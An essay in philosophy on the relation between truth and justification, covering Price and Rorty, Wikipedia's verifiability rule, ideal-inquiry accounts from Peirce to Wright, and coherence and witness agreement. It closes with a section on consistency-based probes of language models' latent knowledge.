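The philosopher Huw Price accepts Rorty's maxim that a difference must show up in practice, but he thinks the difference between truth and justification shows up constantly in conversation. In *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, Price (2026) returns to a thought experiment he first presented in 1999, with Rorty present, about the Mo'ans (from "merely opinionated assertion"). They criticise one another only for insincerity and for believing things without good reasons. If one Mo'an says that Brutus killed Caesar and another says that Cassius did, and both are sincere and have reasons they find good, neither criticises the other.

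When we talk about ice cream, we behave like the Mo'ans. If you prefer strawberry and I prefer chocolate, neither of us is mistaken. But when we disagree about Caesar, we assume that at least one of us is wrong, and we often try to find out who. Price infers that we follow a third norm, truth, in addition to sincerity and justification. He calls truth "the grit that makes our individual opinions engage with one another."

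Rorty gave Price two answers, published in 2010. One was that we treat disagreement as a fault only when it affects something we have to do together. For example, we would start to argue about ice cream if the manufacturers decided to make only one flavour. Price replied that this draws the line in the wrong place, because philosophers argue about many things that don't affect any joint action. Knowles has more sympathy for Rorty here. People often do drop a dispute when it doesn't seem worth the trouble, and Rorty was trying to change our habits as well as describe them, so he could say that we argue about too much.

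Rorty also replied that there could be no Mo'ans, because if creatures never tried to correct one another, nobody would have any reason to interpret their noises as assertions. Price took this as support for his own view, arguing that if nothing we would recognise as assertion remains without the third norm, then the norm makes an enormous difference.

I think Price concludes too much from this. Creatures who had to justify their claims *to one another*, and not just by their own standards, would also correct one another, and perhaps that is all the Mo'ans lack. Michael Bacon and David Macarthur defend Rorty along these lines. They treat justification as social and always open to revision, so someone who meets her community's present standards must still respond to better evidence and methods. Knowles objects that this defence doesn't explain why we excuse disagreements about ice cream, and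 that it relies on a concession Rorty made to the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg in 2000. Rorty accepted then that inquirers try to *get things right* about snow or tables, though not about "reality in itself". Knowles thinks this concession leaves Price little to object to, but that without it Price describes our actual practice better than Rorty does.

In 2026 Price presents the Mo'ans as part of what Bernard Williams called an imaginary genealogy, an invented history that explains what a concept is for. Price argues that to acquire a norm of truth, early speakers would have had to praise people who agreed with them and criticise people who disagreed, and so treat disagreement as a sign that someone was at fault. They already knew how to praise and blame, and only had to extend this to agreement and disagreement. To explain what disagreement was before anyone had the concept of falsehood, Price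 borrows Davidson's description of two creatures that usually react alike to things around them and sometimes notice that their reactions differ. This account doesn't define truth, so Price can agree with Davidson that truth is indefinable.

Knowles, building on work by Paul Showler, argues that the norm might not survive if people believed this story. Someone who learned that she criticises dissenters only because of a natural tendency to do so might well lose interest in criticising them. Price thinks she could no more stop caring about truth than about food or sex. He could add that the norm is useful because it helps people keep track of their surroundings, but Knowles thinks this would commit him to a distinction he has always rejected, between talk that answers to the world and talk that doesn't.

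Even if the norm is stable, it is not enough by itself, since a sect that punishes every heretic also treats disagreement as a fault. The norm gives people a reason to settle their differences, but they need evidence and argument to find out who is wrong. Olsson recommends roughly this division of labour between truth and justification.

### Wikipedia's rule of "verifiability, not truth"

Wikipedia made the difference between truth and justification part of its rules. Most of its editors are anonymous volunteers, so they can't end a dispute by claiming to know the facts. For several years, the opening of its verifiability policy included the sentence "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth." An editor who wanted to add a claim, even a true one, had to be able to cite a reliable source that had already published it.

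Some editors disliked the phrase because others took it to mean that accuracy did not matter. In 2012, after a long public discussion, editors removed it from the opening of the policy but kept the requirement. They replaced it with an explanation that even an editor who is sure something is true needs a source before adding it. Editors adding claims had to do much the same as before, as Rorty would have expected. But many of them evidently cared whether the encyclopedia seemed to abandon truth as a goal, which fits Olsson's view that the higher goal matters to the people doing the work.

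The policy's account of a reliable source also depends on truth. It calls for sources "with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy", and a source is accurate when what it says is true. This is dependence by definition, although it is indirect, because editors assess a source's reputation and not each of its claims. They could have avoided it with a rule that mentioned only, say, a newspaper's circulation, but nobody would want an encyclopedia that relied on such a rule.

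Wikipedia editors settle disputes about sources themselves, by seeking consensus on a public noticeboard. In 2017 they decided that the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, was generally unreliable, citing poor fact-checking and fabrication. To support such a charge, they need to show that some of the paper's stories are false, and they generally do this by citing other sources they already trust.

The rule and the truth can diverge even when someone knows the answer. In 2012 the novelist Philip Roth tried to correct what Wikipedia said about the inspiration for his novel *The Human Stain*. By his account, an administrator told him that the encyclopedia required secondary sources. He then published an open letter in *The New Yorker*, which gave editors something to cite, though he knew no more about his novel than before. But an encyclopedia that accepted private assurances from authors would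 also have to accept them from impostors and from authors with something to hide.

In 2005 the journal *Nature* compared the accuracy of Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by sending scientists pairs of entries on topics in their fields, one from each encyclopedia, without revealing which was which. It received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers counted 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four and three per entry, respectively. They also found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. *Britannica* disputed many of the alleged errors and asked for a retraction, which *Nature* refused.

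The result is impressive for an encyclopedia that was less than five years old, but the study is now more than twenty years old and covered only science. It also can't show how much of the accuracy was due to the verifiability rule, since *Nature* did not compare Wikipedia with a similar encyclopedia that had no such rule. The dispute with *Britannica* illustrates dependence by measurement, because *Nature* needed reviewers who already knew the right answers to count the errors, and *Britannica* did not accept that they always did.

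### The audience for a justification

Rorty says that "justification is relative to an audience". The historian's reasons for thinking that Brutus killed Caesar may satisfy her students but not her colleagues, and Wikipedia's editors may accept a source that both groups distrust. If any audience will do, justification is too easy to get, because a person with a bad argument can look for less demanding listeners. Rorty prefers the standards of educated, tolerant people who are always willing to hear the other side.

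But if those standards are better than others because they lead people to true beliefs more often, then justification depends on truth for its rationale. Rorty can say instead that a better audience is one that is better informed and more imaginative, which avoids the word "true" but makes the standard harder to apply. For any audience, he says, we can imagine another that is better in these ways. The historian can ask her colleagues what they think of her reasons, but she can only guess what people who know things that nobody has yet discovered would say.

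## What ideal inquirers would agree on in place of truth

Rorty thought that for any audience we can imagine a better one. Some philosophers have tried to end this series of better audiences with a best possible one, by defining a true claim as one that people would accept at the end of all inquiry, or in ideal conditions for judging it. They can admit that every living historian may be wrong about Brutus, because no living historian is ideally placed to judge.

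### Peirce's final opinion

Peirce argued in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that people who start with opposite views will reach the same conclusion if they keep investigating, whatever they would like to believe and whichever facts they choose to study. He defined the truth as the opinion that is "fated to be ultimately agreed" on by everyone who investigates, and reality as whatever that opinion is about.

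Facts that leave no evidence are a problem for this view. Caesar surely owned some number of sandals, but if no trace of that number remains, further research won't lead anyone to it. Peirce raised the difficulty himself, mentioning the forgotten details of history. He replied that we have no business assuming that a meaningful question would stay unanswered if investigation went far enough. Astronomers had recently found out what distant stars are made of, which had once looked hopeless. That is good advice for researchers, but it gives us no reason to think that every fact leaves evidence behind.

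Peirce's word "fated" also makes truth depend on a prediction. If a plague killed everyone next year, investigators would never agree about most things, but plenty of claims would still be true. Later philosophers therefore speak of what investigators *would* agree on if they could pursue inquiry to an ideal limit. This view is usually called "Peircean", although Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, doubts that Peirce ever clearly held it.

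Even lasting agreement would not guarantee truth. Künne (1993), in *Truth, rightness, and permanent acceptability*, argues that neither truth nor permanent acceptability guarantees the other. If someone forged a letter in which Brutus boasts of the fatal blow, and a fire then destroyed all evidence of the forgery, historians might accept the letter as genuine forever. The agreement therefore has to come about in good conditions, and it is difficult to explain what those are.

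### Putnam and the chair in the study

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam tried to do so in a position he called internal realism, which he held from the mid-1970s until about 1990. He was arguing against what he called metaphysical realism. Sankey explains in *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect* that, for a metaphysical realist, a theory that is complete, consistent and simple and that predicts every observation correctly might still be false. Putnam replied that to make sense of this we would have to step outside every human point of view and compare the theory with the world, which nobody can do.

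Putnam could not equate truth with justification, because people once had good reasons to believe that the Earth was flat, even though it never was. So in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) he described truth as "an idealization of rational acceptability". A statement is true if people would be justified in accepting it in ideal conditions. He compared these conditions to frictionless surfaces, which physicists reason about although nobody can make one. The comparison is imperfect, because an engineer can measure how much friction remains, while Putnam admitted that we can't be certain we have come close enough to ideal conditions.

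Many readers took Putnam's ideal conditions to be a single state of knowledge in which people could settle every question. In the preface to *Realism with a Human Face* (1990), he said that he had never believed in such a state. Which conditions are good depends on the statement. Putnam can check "There is a chair in my study" by looking, provided that he is in the study, the lights are on or daylight is coming through the window, nothing is wrong with his eyes, his mind is clear, and he has not taken drugs or undergone hypnosis. He suggested that we could stop talking about ideal conditions and speak of better and worse ones for each statement.

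Putnam rejected a single ideal state because some discoveries rule out others. If inquirers established that nobody will ever find out whether Brutus killed Caesar, they could not also find out whether he did. Wright objects that unless the claim about Brutus must be either true or false, the example doesn't show that ideal inquirers would miss a truth. Someone who ties truth to ideal belief isn't entitled to assume this about a claim on which ideal inquirers would reach no verdict. Putnam's change is still a great improvement in practice, since he can get into good conditions for judging the chair by walking down the hall.

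### Habermas and the ideal discussion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas idealised the discussion rather than the evidence. In a 1973 essay on theories of truth, he described an *ideal speech situation*, in which everyone has the same chance to speak, anyone may question any claim, nobody uses threats or deception, and people change their minds only because of better arguments. On his account, a claim is true if everyone who could join such a discussion would agree to it. He held that people who argue seriously have to treat their discussion as if it met these conditions, though he did not think real discussions do.

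We can describe most of these conditions without using the word "true". But a fair discussion does not supply missing evidence. People in the Bronze Age could have discussed the shape of the Earth with perfect fairness and agreed that it was flat. If Habermas also required the speakers to have all the relevant evidence, he would face the same question as Putnam about what that evidence includes.

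In *Truth and Justification* (1999), Habermas gave up this account of truth, partly in response to criticism from Albrecht Wellmer and Cristina Lafont. He accepted that a claim could turn out to be false even if people had agreed to it in ideal conditions. On his later view, people take many things to be true when they act, as anyone crossing a bridge takes it to be safe. If something goes wrong, they start to argue about it, and when they have no more reason for doubt, they go back to acting. In arguing, they aim at a truth that their agreement does not define. He kept the older account for moral rightness, because he thought that moral claims, unlike claims about bridges, do not describe a world that exists independently of us.

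### Plantinga's objection

In 1982 the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that accounts like Peirce's and Putnam's have an absurd consequence. In Wright's reconstruction of the argument, P is any claim, Q is the claim that conditions for judging are ideal, and B(P) means that people in those conditions believe P. ↔ means "if and only if", and Q □→ B(P) means "if Q were the case, B(P) would be the case".

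1. Necessarily, P is true ↔ (Q □→ B(P)). This is the proposed account of truth. It holds necessarily because it is supposed to follow from the concept of truth.
2. The account covers every claim, including Q itself. So, necessarily, Q is true ↔ (Q □→ B(Q)).
3. Suppose that conditions could be ideal without anyone believing that they were. Q would then be true, so by step 2, Q □→ B(Q) would hold. But since Q would be the case, B(Q) would have to be the case too, which contradicts the supposition.
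4. So, necessarily, if Q is the case, B(Q) is the case.
5. A connection that holds necessarily also holds in whatever situation we would be in if Q were the case. So Q □→ B(Q).
6. This is the right-hand side of step 2. So Q is true.
7. By the equivalence schema, Q. Conditions for judging are *already* ideal.

Nobody who defends such an account believes this. Putnam had compared ideal conditions to frictionless surfaces precisely because we are not in them.

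As a simpler example, suppose a woman lying in bed explains "It is true that p" as "If I were at the window, I would see that p". This works well enough for "It is raining". But if she were at the window, she would also see that she was at the window. So by her explanation, it is true that she is at the window, although she is in bed.

Plantinga took the argument further. If we add the principle that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary, then conditions are ideal in every possible situation. They could not be ideal without someone to judge, and human beings might never have existed. Brogaard and Salerno (2005) report in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy* that Plantinga concluded that the only sensible way to hold such an account of truth is to believe in God.

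One response is to keep only half of the account, the claim that if P is true, people in ideal conditions would believe it. This blocks step 6, but it allows people in ideal conditions to believe falsehoods, which Putnam wanted to rule out.

Wright thinks the form of the account is at fault. He lets Q be the claim that some being believes every truth and no falsehood, and lets B(P) mean that this being believes P. The same steps then prove that the being exists. Yet even an atheist can agree that such a being, if it existed, would believe exactly the truths. The connection between ideal belief and truth seems fine here, so something must be wrong with the way step 1 expresses it.

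### The conditional fallacy

The mistake is clearest in the claim that ideal conditions for judging will never exist. This is probably true, but according to the account, it is true only if people in ideal conditions would believe it. Those people would be wrong to believe it, since they would be in such conditions themselves. If they would not believe it, the account implies that the claim is false and that ideal conditions will exist one day. If they would believe it, then people can be wrong even in ideal conditions, which defeats the purpose of the account.

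Philosophers call this the *conditional fallacy*, a name from a 1978 article by Robert Shope. The fallacy is to equate a claim with a statement about what would happen in certain circumstances, when those circumstances could change whether the claim is true.

Putnam's move to separate conditions for each claim does not avoid the fallacy. His good conditions for judging the claim about the chair require him to be in his study, and it would be natural to use the same conditions for "Nobody is in my study". But if he went in to check, he would believe that somebody was there, so the account makes the claim false even when the study is empty. He could look through the window instead, but that would not help with "Nobody is looking into my study".

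Separate conditions seem to help with Plantinga's argument. In step 2, we applied the account to Q itself, assuming that conditions ideal for judging anything are also ideal for judging whether conditions are ideal. If each claim has its own good conditions, we need a reason for that assumption. For example, conditions good enough for judging whether there is a chair may not be good enough for judging whether *those conditions* hold.

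Wright suspects that good conditions for judging whether there is a chair in the study are sometimes also good conditions for judging whether those conditions hold. A person standing in a well-lit study with good eyesight and a clear head seems well placed to tell that all of this is true of her. If so, Plantinga's argument works again, and we can prove that Putnam is in his study with the lights on, regardless of where he actually is. Wright challenges his readers to name a further condition that would help with judging the conditions but not with judging the chair.

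One way to check whether someone is in good conditions for judging is to test their blood for drugs. But then someone has to judge whether the laboratory did the test properly, and good conditions for that judgment will include further checks, so the downward regress recurs. This makes Putnam's account harder to apply but does not refute it, since people can be in good conditions without having checked that they are.

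Brogaard and Salerno offer a case in which no further condition could help. Let E be the claim that conditions are good for judging some claim or other. If conditions are good for judging E, then they are good for judging some claim, so E is true. They show that a version of Plantinga's argument requires only that good conditions for judging a claim imply the claim. It follows that E is necessarily true. Conditions can be good for judging only if there is someone to judge, so a universe without thinkers is impossible. They regard this as a form of idealism.

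Moretti, in *Brogaard and Salerno on antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, objects to the rule in step 5, which lets us infer "if Q were the case, B(Q) would be the case" from "necessarily, if Q then B(Q)". Anyone who accepts the rule without restriction must accept every conditional that starts from an impossibility, including "If water were an element, we could break it into hydrogen and oxygen", which looks false. A defender of the account can therefore reject the rule, and with it the proof. In a later article, *Antirealism and the Conditional Fallacy*, Moretti and Patrick Girard also conclude that such arguments are valid only on controversial metaphysical assumptions.

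This may save the possibility of a universe without thinkers, but it doesn't help with the empty study. It's possible for Putnam to walk into his study, and we don't need a disputed rule to see that somebody would then be in it.

### Wright's repair

Wright's solution is to move the good conditions to the front of the sentence. Putnam's account had this form:

P is true if and only if people would believe P if they judged it in good conditions.

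Wright replaces it with this:

If people judged P in good conditions, P would be true if and only if they believed it.

The first version uses what people would believe in good conditions to decide whether P is true *now*. Wright's version compares their belief with what would be true *in those conditions*. If Putnam went into his empty study, "Nobody is in my study" would be false and he would not believe it, so belief and truth would match. If conditions became ideal, the claim "Conditions will never be ideal" would be false, and people would not believe it either. Likewise, a being who knew everything would believe everything that would be true if that being existed.

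The repair also deals with a puzzle that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. In Wright's version, it concerns claims such as "Caesar owned an even number of sandals, and nobody will ever rationally believe that he did". Countless claims like this must be true, because people never check most things. But nobody can rationally believe one in good conditions, because rationally believing the part about the sandals would make the rest false. Under Putnam's account, then, no such claim could be true. Wright's principle avoids this problem. If someone judged the claim in good conditions, it would be false, either because the number was odd or because she now believed that it was even, and she would not believe the whole claim.

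Wright acknowledges that this leaves him without a definition of truth. His principle applies only when somebody judges P in good conditions, so it does not explain what it is for P to be true in other situations. It also uses the word "true" in a place where applying the principle cannot eliminate it. Wright offers the principle as a constraint that is part of the concept of truth. The constraint still rules out what Putnam most wanted to rule out, a theory that is ideal by every human standard but false.

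### Truths that nobody can reach

By the time Wright proposed this repair, Putnam had abandoned his earlier account. In lectures published in 1994, he discussed Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted in 1893 of murdering her father and stepmother. Perhaps nobody will ever establish whether she did it. Putnam said that if it is true that she killed them with an axe, what makes it true is simply that she did.

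Wright thinks Putnam could have said this without giving up the link between truth and good conditions. A witness in the house would have had good conditions for judging the claim about Lizzie Borden. We can't be in those conditions now because we were born too late, but a person could have known what happened. Similarly, someone who stood beside Caesar with a clear view and a doctor's understanding of wounds could have judged whether Brutus killed him.

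This witness would seldom be wrong about Brutus, unlike the judge in the opening example, who had only the surviving evidence. But we can approximate that judge by reading all the sources, and we can't consult the witness. Giving the ideal judge more of what she needs to be right makes us less able to find out what she would say.

Putnam's harder example was the claim that there are no intelligent extraterrestrials. In *Reply to Massimo Dell'Utri*, he says that if this is true, we can very probably never know it. Wright replies that good conditions for judging the claim would include a thorough understanding of how intelligent life arises and how matter is distributed through the universe. We may be unable to gather that much information, but that is again a limit on our opportunities.

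But someone with this understanding could be fully justified in concluding that intelligent life had almost certainly arisen on many planets and still be wrong, because by a fluke it had arisen only on ours. Wright accepts that anyone who allows for this possibility has to give up his principle for claims of this kind. Putnam answered him in *When “Evidence Transcendence” Is Not Malign* (2001), and Yokoyama (2020), in *Rational Acceptability and Truth*, still classes Putnam's later view as realist and Wright's as anti-realist.

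### Describing good conditions without using truth

None of these accounts is informative until someone explains what good conditions are. If we define them as *whatever it takes* to judge the claim correctly, Wright's principle is true of every claim, but only by definition, because judging correctly means believing P if and only if P is true. Wright points out that even the most extreme realist could accept the principle in that form.

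The alternative is a *constructive specification*, which describes good conditions without saying "whatever it takes to be right", as Putnam does when he describes himself in his study. But meeting such conditions may not guarantee a true belief. If a friend has put a cardboard stage prop behind the desk, Putnam may meet all his own conditions and still falsely believe that there is a chair. He could add that nobody has put a fake chair in the room, but then a clever arrangement of mirrors might deceive him. If he ends the list with "and nothing else is misleading me", he is again saying "whatever it takes to be right".

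Deciding what goes on the list also depends partly on truth. People know that drugs can spoil perception because drugged people have reported things that were not there, and to notice this, somebody had to know what was there. This is a fairly mild case of dependence by measurement, since a few easy cases are enough to show that a drug causes hallucinations.

Wright nevertheless defends constructive specification. On his view, the concept of truth requires only that *some* suitable list exists for each claim, not that we can write it down in full or that any particular list is correct by definition. The cardboard chair therefore shows that Putnam's list was incomplete, not that there is no complete one. If scientists discover new sources of error, we can add them to the list. We already do this when we judge whether someone was in a position to see something, and the vagueness of Wright's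 lists is no worse than that of the word "visible".

Wright's argument that a suitable list always exists starts from how we explain ignorance. Nobody can tell whether Brutus gave the fatal wound because the witnesses are dead and their reports are incomplete. This explanation implies that someone who was there with a clear view could have told. Similarly, if an object is too far away or too small for us to see, we can describe a person who is closer to it or has sharper eyes. Wright argues that ordinary ignorance always comes from limits like these, which other thinkers might not have had.

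A philosopher who denies this would have to hold that some facts are hidden from *every* possible thinker. Wright associates this view with the picture of an "interface" between the mind and the world, on which we are aware only of our own sensations and have to guess at what causes them. Even with perfect eyesight and good lighting, seeming to see a chair would then never guarantee that one is there. Putnam had come to reject this picture and to hold that we simply see chairs. Wright argues that anyone who agrees with Putnam should also accept that people who look for a chair in suitable conditions, which we can describe, will correctly judge whether one is there.

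Timothy Williamson raised a difficulty for this last step. Even an excellent cyclist may occasionally fall off on a good road for no reason anyone can find, and perception may occasionally fail in the same way. Wright answers by weakening the principle to say that belief and truth would *usually* match in good conditions. This seems reasonable, but a claim can then be false even when someone in good conditions believes it, and only repeated judgments would be likely to reveal the error.

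Wright's case is strong for claims about chairs and stabbings, where we know roughly what a good view would be. It is weaker for claims that even the best-placed thinker could reach only by an uncertain inference, and he leaves open whether his principle extends to them. The case also has limited value for someone who wants a target, because knowing that a suitable list exists does not help her if she cannot tell whether a given list is the right one.

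Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a well-known proposal for the design of advanced AI, has this problem. It suggests that such a system should aim at what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Those wishes depend on what idealised people would conclude about the world and themselves. A person can know only what is true, so "knew more" already uses the notion of truth. A programmer could replace it with something more constructive, such as having read every book in a large library, but some of the books will contain errors. "Thought faster" is already constructive, but people who think faster may also reach their mistakes sooner. Wright could say that some better description exists, but the programmer has to choose one, and the system would then pursue the wishes that follow from it, including any that result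 from its faults.

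## Coherence in place of truth

Coherence is an attractive target because anyone can examine whether her own beliefs fit together, whereas nobody can consult a perfectly placed judge. A set of claims is *coherent* if it is consistent and its members support one another. "Brutus attended the Senate that day", "Brutus had a dagger" and "Brutus left Rome soon afterwards" form a coherent set. If we keep the first claim and replace the others with "Lead melts at 327 degrees" and "Herons eat fish", the set is still consistent, but no member gives a reason to believe another.

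In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis made the idea of support more exact by defining a set as coherent if each member becomes more probable when all the others are assumed true. Some sets meet this definition even though their members fit together poorly. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, imagines a town where all and only students like parties, all and only people in their eighties watch birds, and very few people in their eighties are students. Someone says that a murder suspect is a student, likes parties, is in his eighties and watches birds. Each claim gets support from the other three, since a partygoer must be a student and a birdwatcher must be in his eighties. But if the suspect is a birdwatcher in his eighties, he is very unlikely to be a student who likes parties.

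Both parts of the definition use the notion of truth. Claims are consistent if they could all be true together, and Lewis's test of support starts by assuming that some claims are true. A logician can avoid the word by calling a set consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction from it using certain listed rules. But the usual reason for choosing those rules is that they never lead from truths to a falsehood, so the rationale for the definition still depends on the notion of truth.

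In 1912, Bertrand Russell made the related argument that we must already take the law of non-contradiction to be true to say that two claims cohere, so coherence can't explain why that law is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* suggests that coherentists could reply that the law is true because it coheres with what people believe, including the belief that nobody could reason or communicate without it. This reply is at least consistent, but it will only satisfy someone who already accepts that coherence determines what is true.

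### Russell's objection

A coherence theory of truth holds that a claim is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of claims. Idealists such as F. H. Bradley found this natural because they thought of reality as something like a collection of beliefs. In 1939, Brand Blanshard argued for the theory on the grounds that we test claims by coherence. If truth consisted in matching facts outside our beliefs, he said, even a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match them, so coherence would not be a test of truth. Nicholas Rescher replied that this follows only if the test is infallible. A smoke alarm, for example, is a test for fire even though burnt toast sometimes sets it off.

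Russell had raised the best-known objection in 1907: many contradictory stories are each coherent. "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with one set of claims, and "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with another, which might include a victim, a trial and a grieving family. (Russell's own example concerned a bishop, and The Philosophers' Magazine calls the argument the "Bishop Stubbs objection".) If coherence with any set were enough for truth, both claims would be true. Preferring the largest or simplest set doesn't help, because a novelist could make the false story just as large and simple.

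Coherentists answer that the set must contain the beliefs people actually hold, and nobody believes the story of the hanging. This deals with Russell's example, but in 1989 Ralph Walker asked what makes it true that people believe one set rather than another. If this is simply a fact about people, at least one truth seems not to consist in coherence. If it is true because people believe that they believe it, the same question arises about that further belief. The novelist can also add "People believe that Jane Austen was hanged" to her story without making it incoherent.

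James Young replies that there can be a fact about what people believe even if the *truth* of the claim that they believe it consists in coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the regress is harmless, because a correspondence theorist must also say that "this claim corresponds to the facts" corresponds to the facts. Young's reply keeps the theory consistent, but the fact about what people believe, not coherence, determines which set is the right one.

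The beliefs people actually hold also leave some questions open. No belief about the number of Caesar's sandals coheres with them better than its rivals, so a coherentist of this kind has to accept that some such claims are neither true nor false. Colin McGinn draws a stranger consequence from coherentism. Suppose the claim that snow falls is true if and only if the belief that snow falls coheres with other beliefs. Then, by the equivalence schema, snow falls if and only if that belief coheres with others, but snow presumably fell before anyone believed anything.

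Most coherentists today claim only that coherence *justifies* beliefs, and they don't define truth as coherence. They therefore need coherence to be a good sign of truth.

### Two witnesses and ten suspects

Lewis thought it could be, and compared the case to unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. There are so many false stories that two liars would seldom choose the same one.

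Suppose the police have ten suspects, each equally likely to be the culprit. Each witness names the culprit with probability 0.5 and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, so she names any particular innocent suspect with probability 1/18. A witness names Steve. The probability that Steve is guilty and she names him is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability that he is innocent and she names him is 0.9 × 1/18, which is also 0.05. Her report therefore raises the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to 0.5.

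If a second, independent witness also names Steve, the two figures become 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025 and 0.9 × (1/18)² ≈ 0.0028. The probability that he is guilty is now 0.025/(0.025 + 0.0028), or 0.9. A third such witness would raise it to 0.99. If the second witness had named Martin instead, Steve's probability would have fallen to 0.35, the same as Martin's.

The next table varies the witnesses and leaves their reports alone. In each case, two people name Steve.

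| The witnesses | Probability that Steve is guilty |
|---|---|
| Each names the culprit half the time, independently | 0.90 |
| The same, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the second copies the first | 0.79 |
| The same, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the second copies the first | 0.59 |
| The second always copies the first | 0.50 |
| Both pick a suspect at random | 0.10 |
| Both try to protect the culprit and name him only 5 per cent of the time | 0.02 |

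The reports are equally coherent in every row, but the probability ranges from 0.90 to 0.02. Agreement is evidence only if the witnesses are at least partly independent and do better than chance. Even a small risk of copying lowers the probability substantially. We also need a source for the figure of 0.5, such as earlier cases in which the police established who was guilty, and this is an example of dependence by measurement.

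Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that the witnesses need no credibility of their own, because if they are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only explanation. Michael Huemer (in 1997) and Olsson (in 2002) proved him wrong on the standard definitions. A witness has no credibility if her report doesn't change the probability that Steve is guilty, which means that she is equally likely to name him whether or not he did it. Witnesses are independent if, once we know whether Steve did it, learning what one says doesn't change the probability of what the other will say. So two independent witnesses without credibility are also equally likely to *both* name Steve whether or not he did it, and their agreement leaves the probability of his guilt at 0.1.

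Huemer no longer accepts either definition. According to Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Huemer showed that, under his new definitions, agreement can justify a belief from scratch. Olsson also points out that the old definition of independence has proved extremely useful elsewhere, so giving it up is a major loss.

### Why more coherence need not mean more truth

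A coherentist might accept all this and still hold that, when witnesses are independent and fairly reliable, more coherent reports are more likely to be true. To assess this, we need a way to measure coherence. Olsson's article discusses two measures that many philosophers have used since:

C₁ = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

C₂ = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

C₁ measures how far two claims overlap. C₂, which Tomoji Shogenji proposed, divides the probability that both are true by what that probability would be if they were independent. If both witnesses name Steve, C₁ is 1 and C₂ is 10. If both say "Steve, Martin or David", C₁ is still 1, but C₂ falls to 3.3, because agreement on a vague claim is less striking. If one says "Steve, Martin or David" and the other says "Steve, John or James", C₁ is 0.2 and C₂ is 1.1.

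Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that no measure of coherence could work, because adding a claim can make a set more coherent but never makes it more probable. Suppose Jane says Tweety is a bird and Carl says Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick says Tweety is a penguin. But all three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two alone. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this ignores some of the evidence. We should ask how probable the claims are *given that people reported them*, and Rick's report is new evidence. They found cases in which the larger set is both more coherent and more probable given the reports.

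This suggests a fairer test. A coherence measure is *truth conducive* if, other things being equal, a set of reported claims that it ranks as more coherent is always more likely to be true as a whole. Two proofs show that no informative measure is truth conducive, even if the witnesses are independent and individually credible.

Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first in 2003. They compare two sets of three claims, with one witness per claim, and hold fixed the witnesses' reliability and the prior probability that all three claims are true. The numbers below illustrate the method. A "2 to 1" witness is twice as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false.

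| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | All true, given 2 to 1 witnesses | All true, given 10 to 1 witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 10% | 30% | 0% | 60% | 31% | 77% |
| Second set | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% | 29% | 85% |

The figure of 31 per cent comes from halving the weight of each possibility once for every false claim in it: 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/8). The first set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are poor, and the second if they are good. A coherence measure depends only on the claims, so it must rank the two sets the same way in both cases and will be wrong in one of them.

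Olsson's 2005 proof needs only two witnesses who agree, but it leaves their reliability uncertain. Suppose that a reliable witness always names the culprit, an unreliable one names a suspect at random, and both witnesses name Steve. If each has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, Steve is guilty with probability 0.93 if there are ten suspects and 0.90 if there are two. If each has only a 20 per cent chance, the probability is 0.58 with ten suspects and 0.69 with two. So a measure that ranks one of these agreements above the other, as C₂ does, will rank them wrongly at some levels of reliability. C₁ avoids the problem by giving both a score of 1, but only because it is uninformative about such cases.

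Critics mostly attack the phrase "other things being equal". Olsson, for example, fixes the chance of reliability but lets the prior probability of the claim vary, and someone could insist on fixing that too. But Bovens and Hartmann do fix it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if we keep adding such conditions, coherence will eventually be truth conducive by definition.

The proofs concern what *always* holds, but Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, for almost all the measures philosophers have seriously proposed, the more coherent set is usually the more probable one. Incoherence is also a useful warning. If Anna believes that the bank is open and that it closes on Sundays, and then remembers that it is Sunday, she has a reason to think again before she knows which belief is false.

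### Searching a language model for consistency

Checking whether a model's answers fit together requires no answer key, so engineers have tried to use consistency to find out what a model knows, and even to train it. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search*. They gave a language model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that turns the activations into a probability that the answer is true. If p⁺ is the probability for "yes" and p⁻ the probability for "no", training minimises

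(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The formula uses no correct answers, but the probes often classified answers more accurately than the model did when asked directly.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* with what amounts to Russell's objection. They proved that a probe can satisfy the formula perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, if half the questions end with an irrelevant word, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 for those questions, and do the reverse for the others. Its answers would be perfectly consistent but unrelated to truth. When the researchers added irrelevant words to real questions, the probes often learned to detect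 those words.

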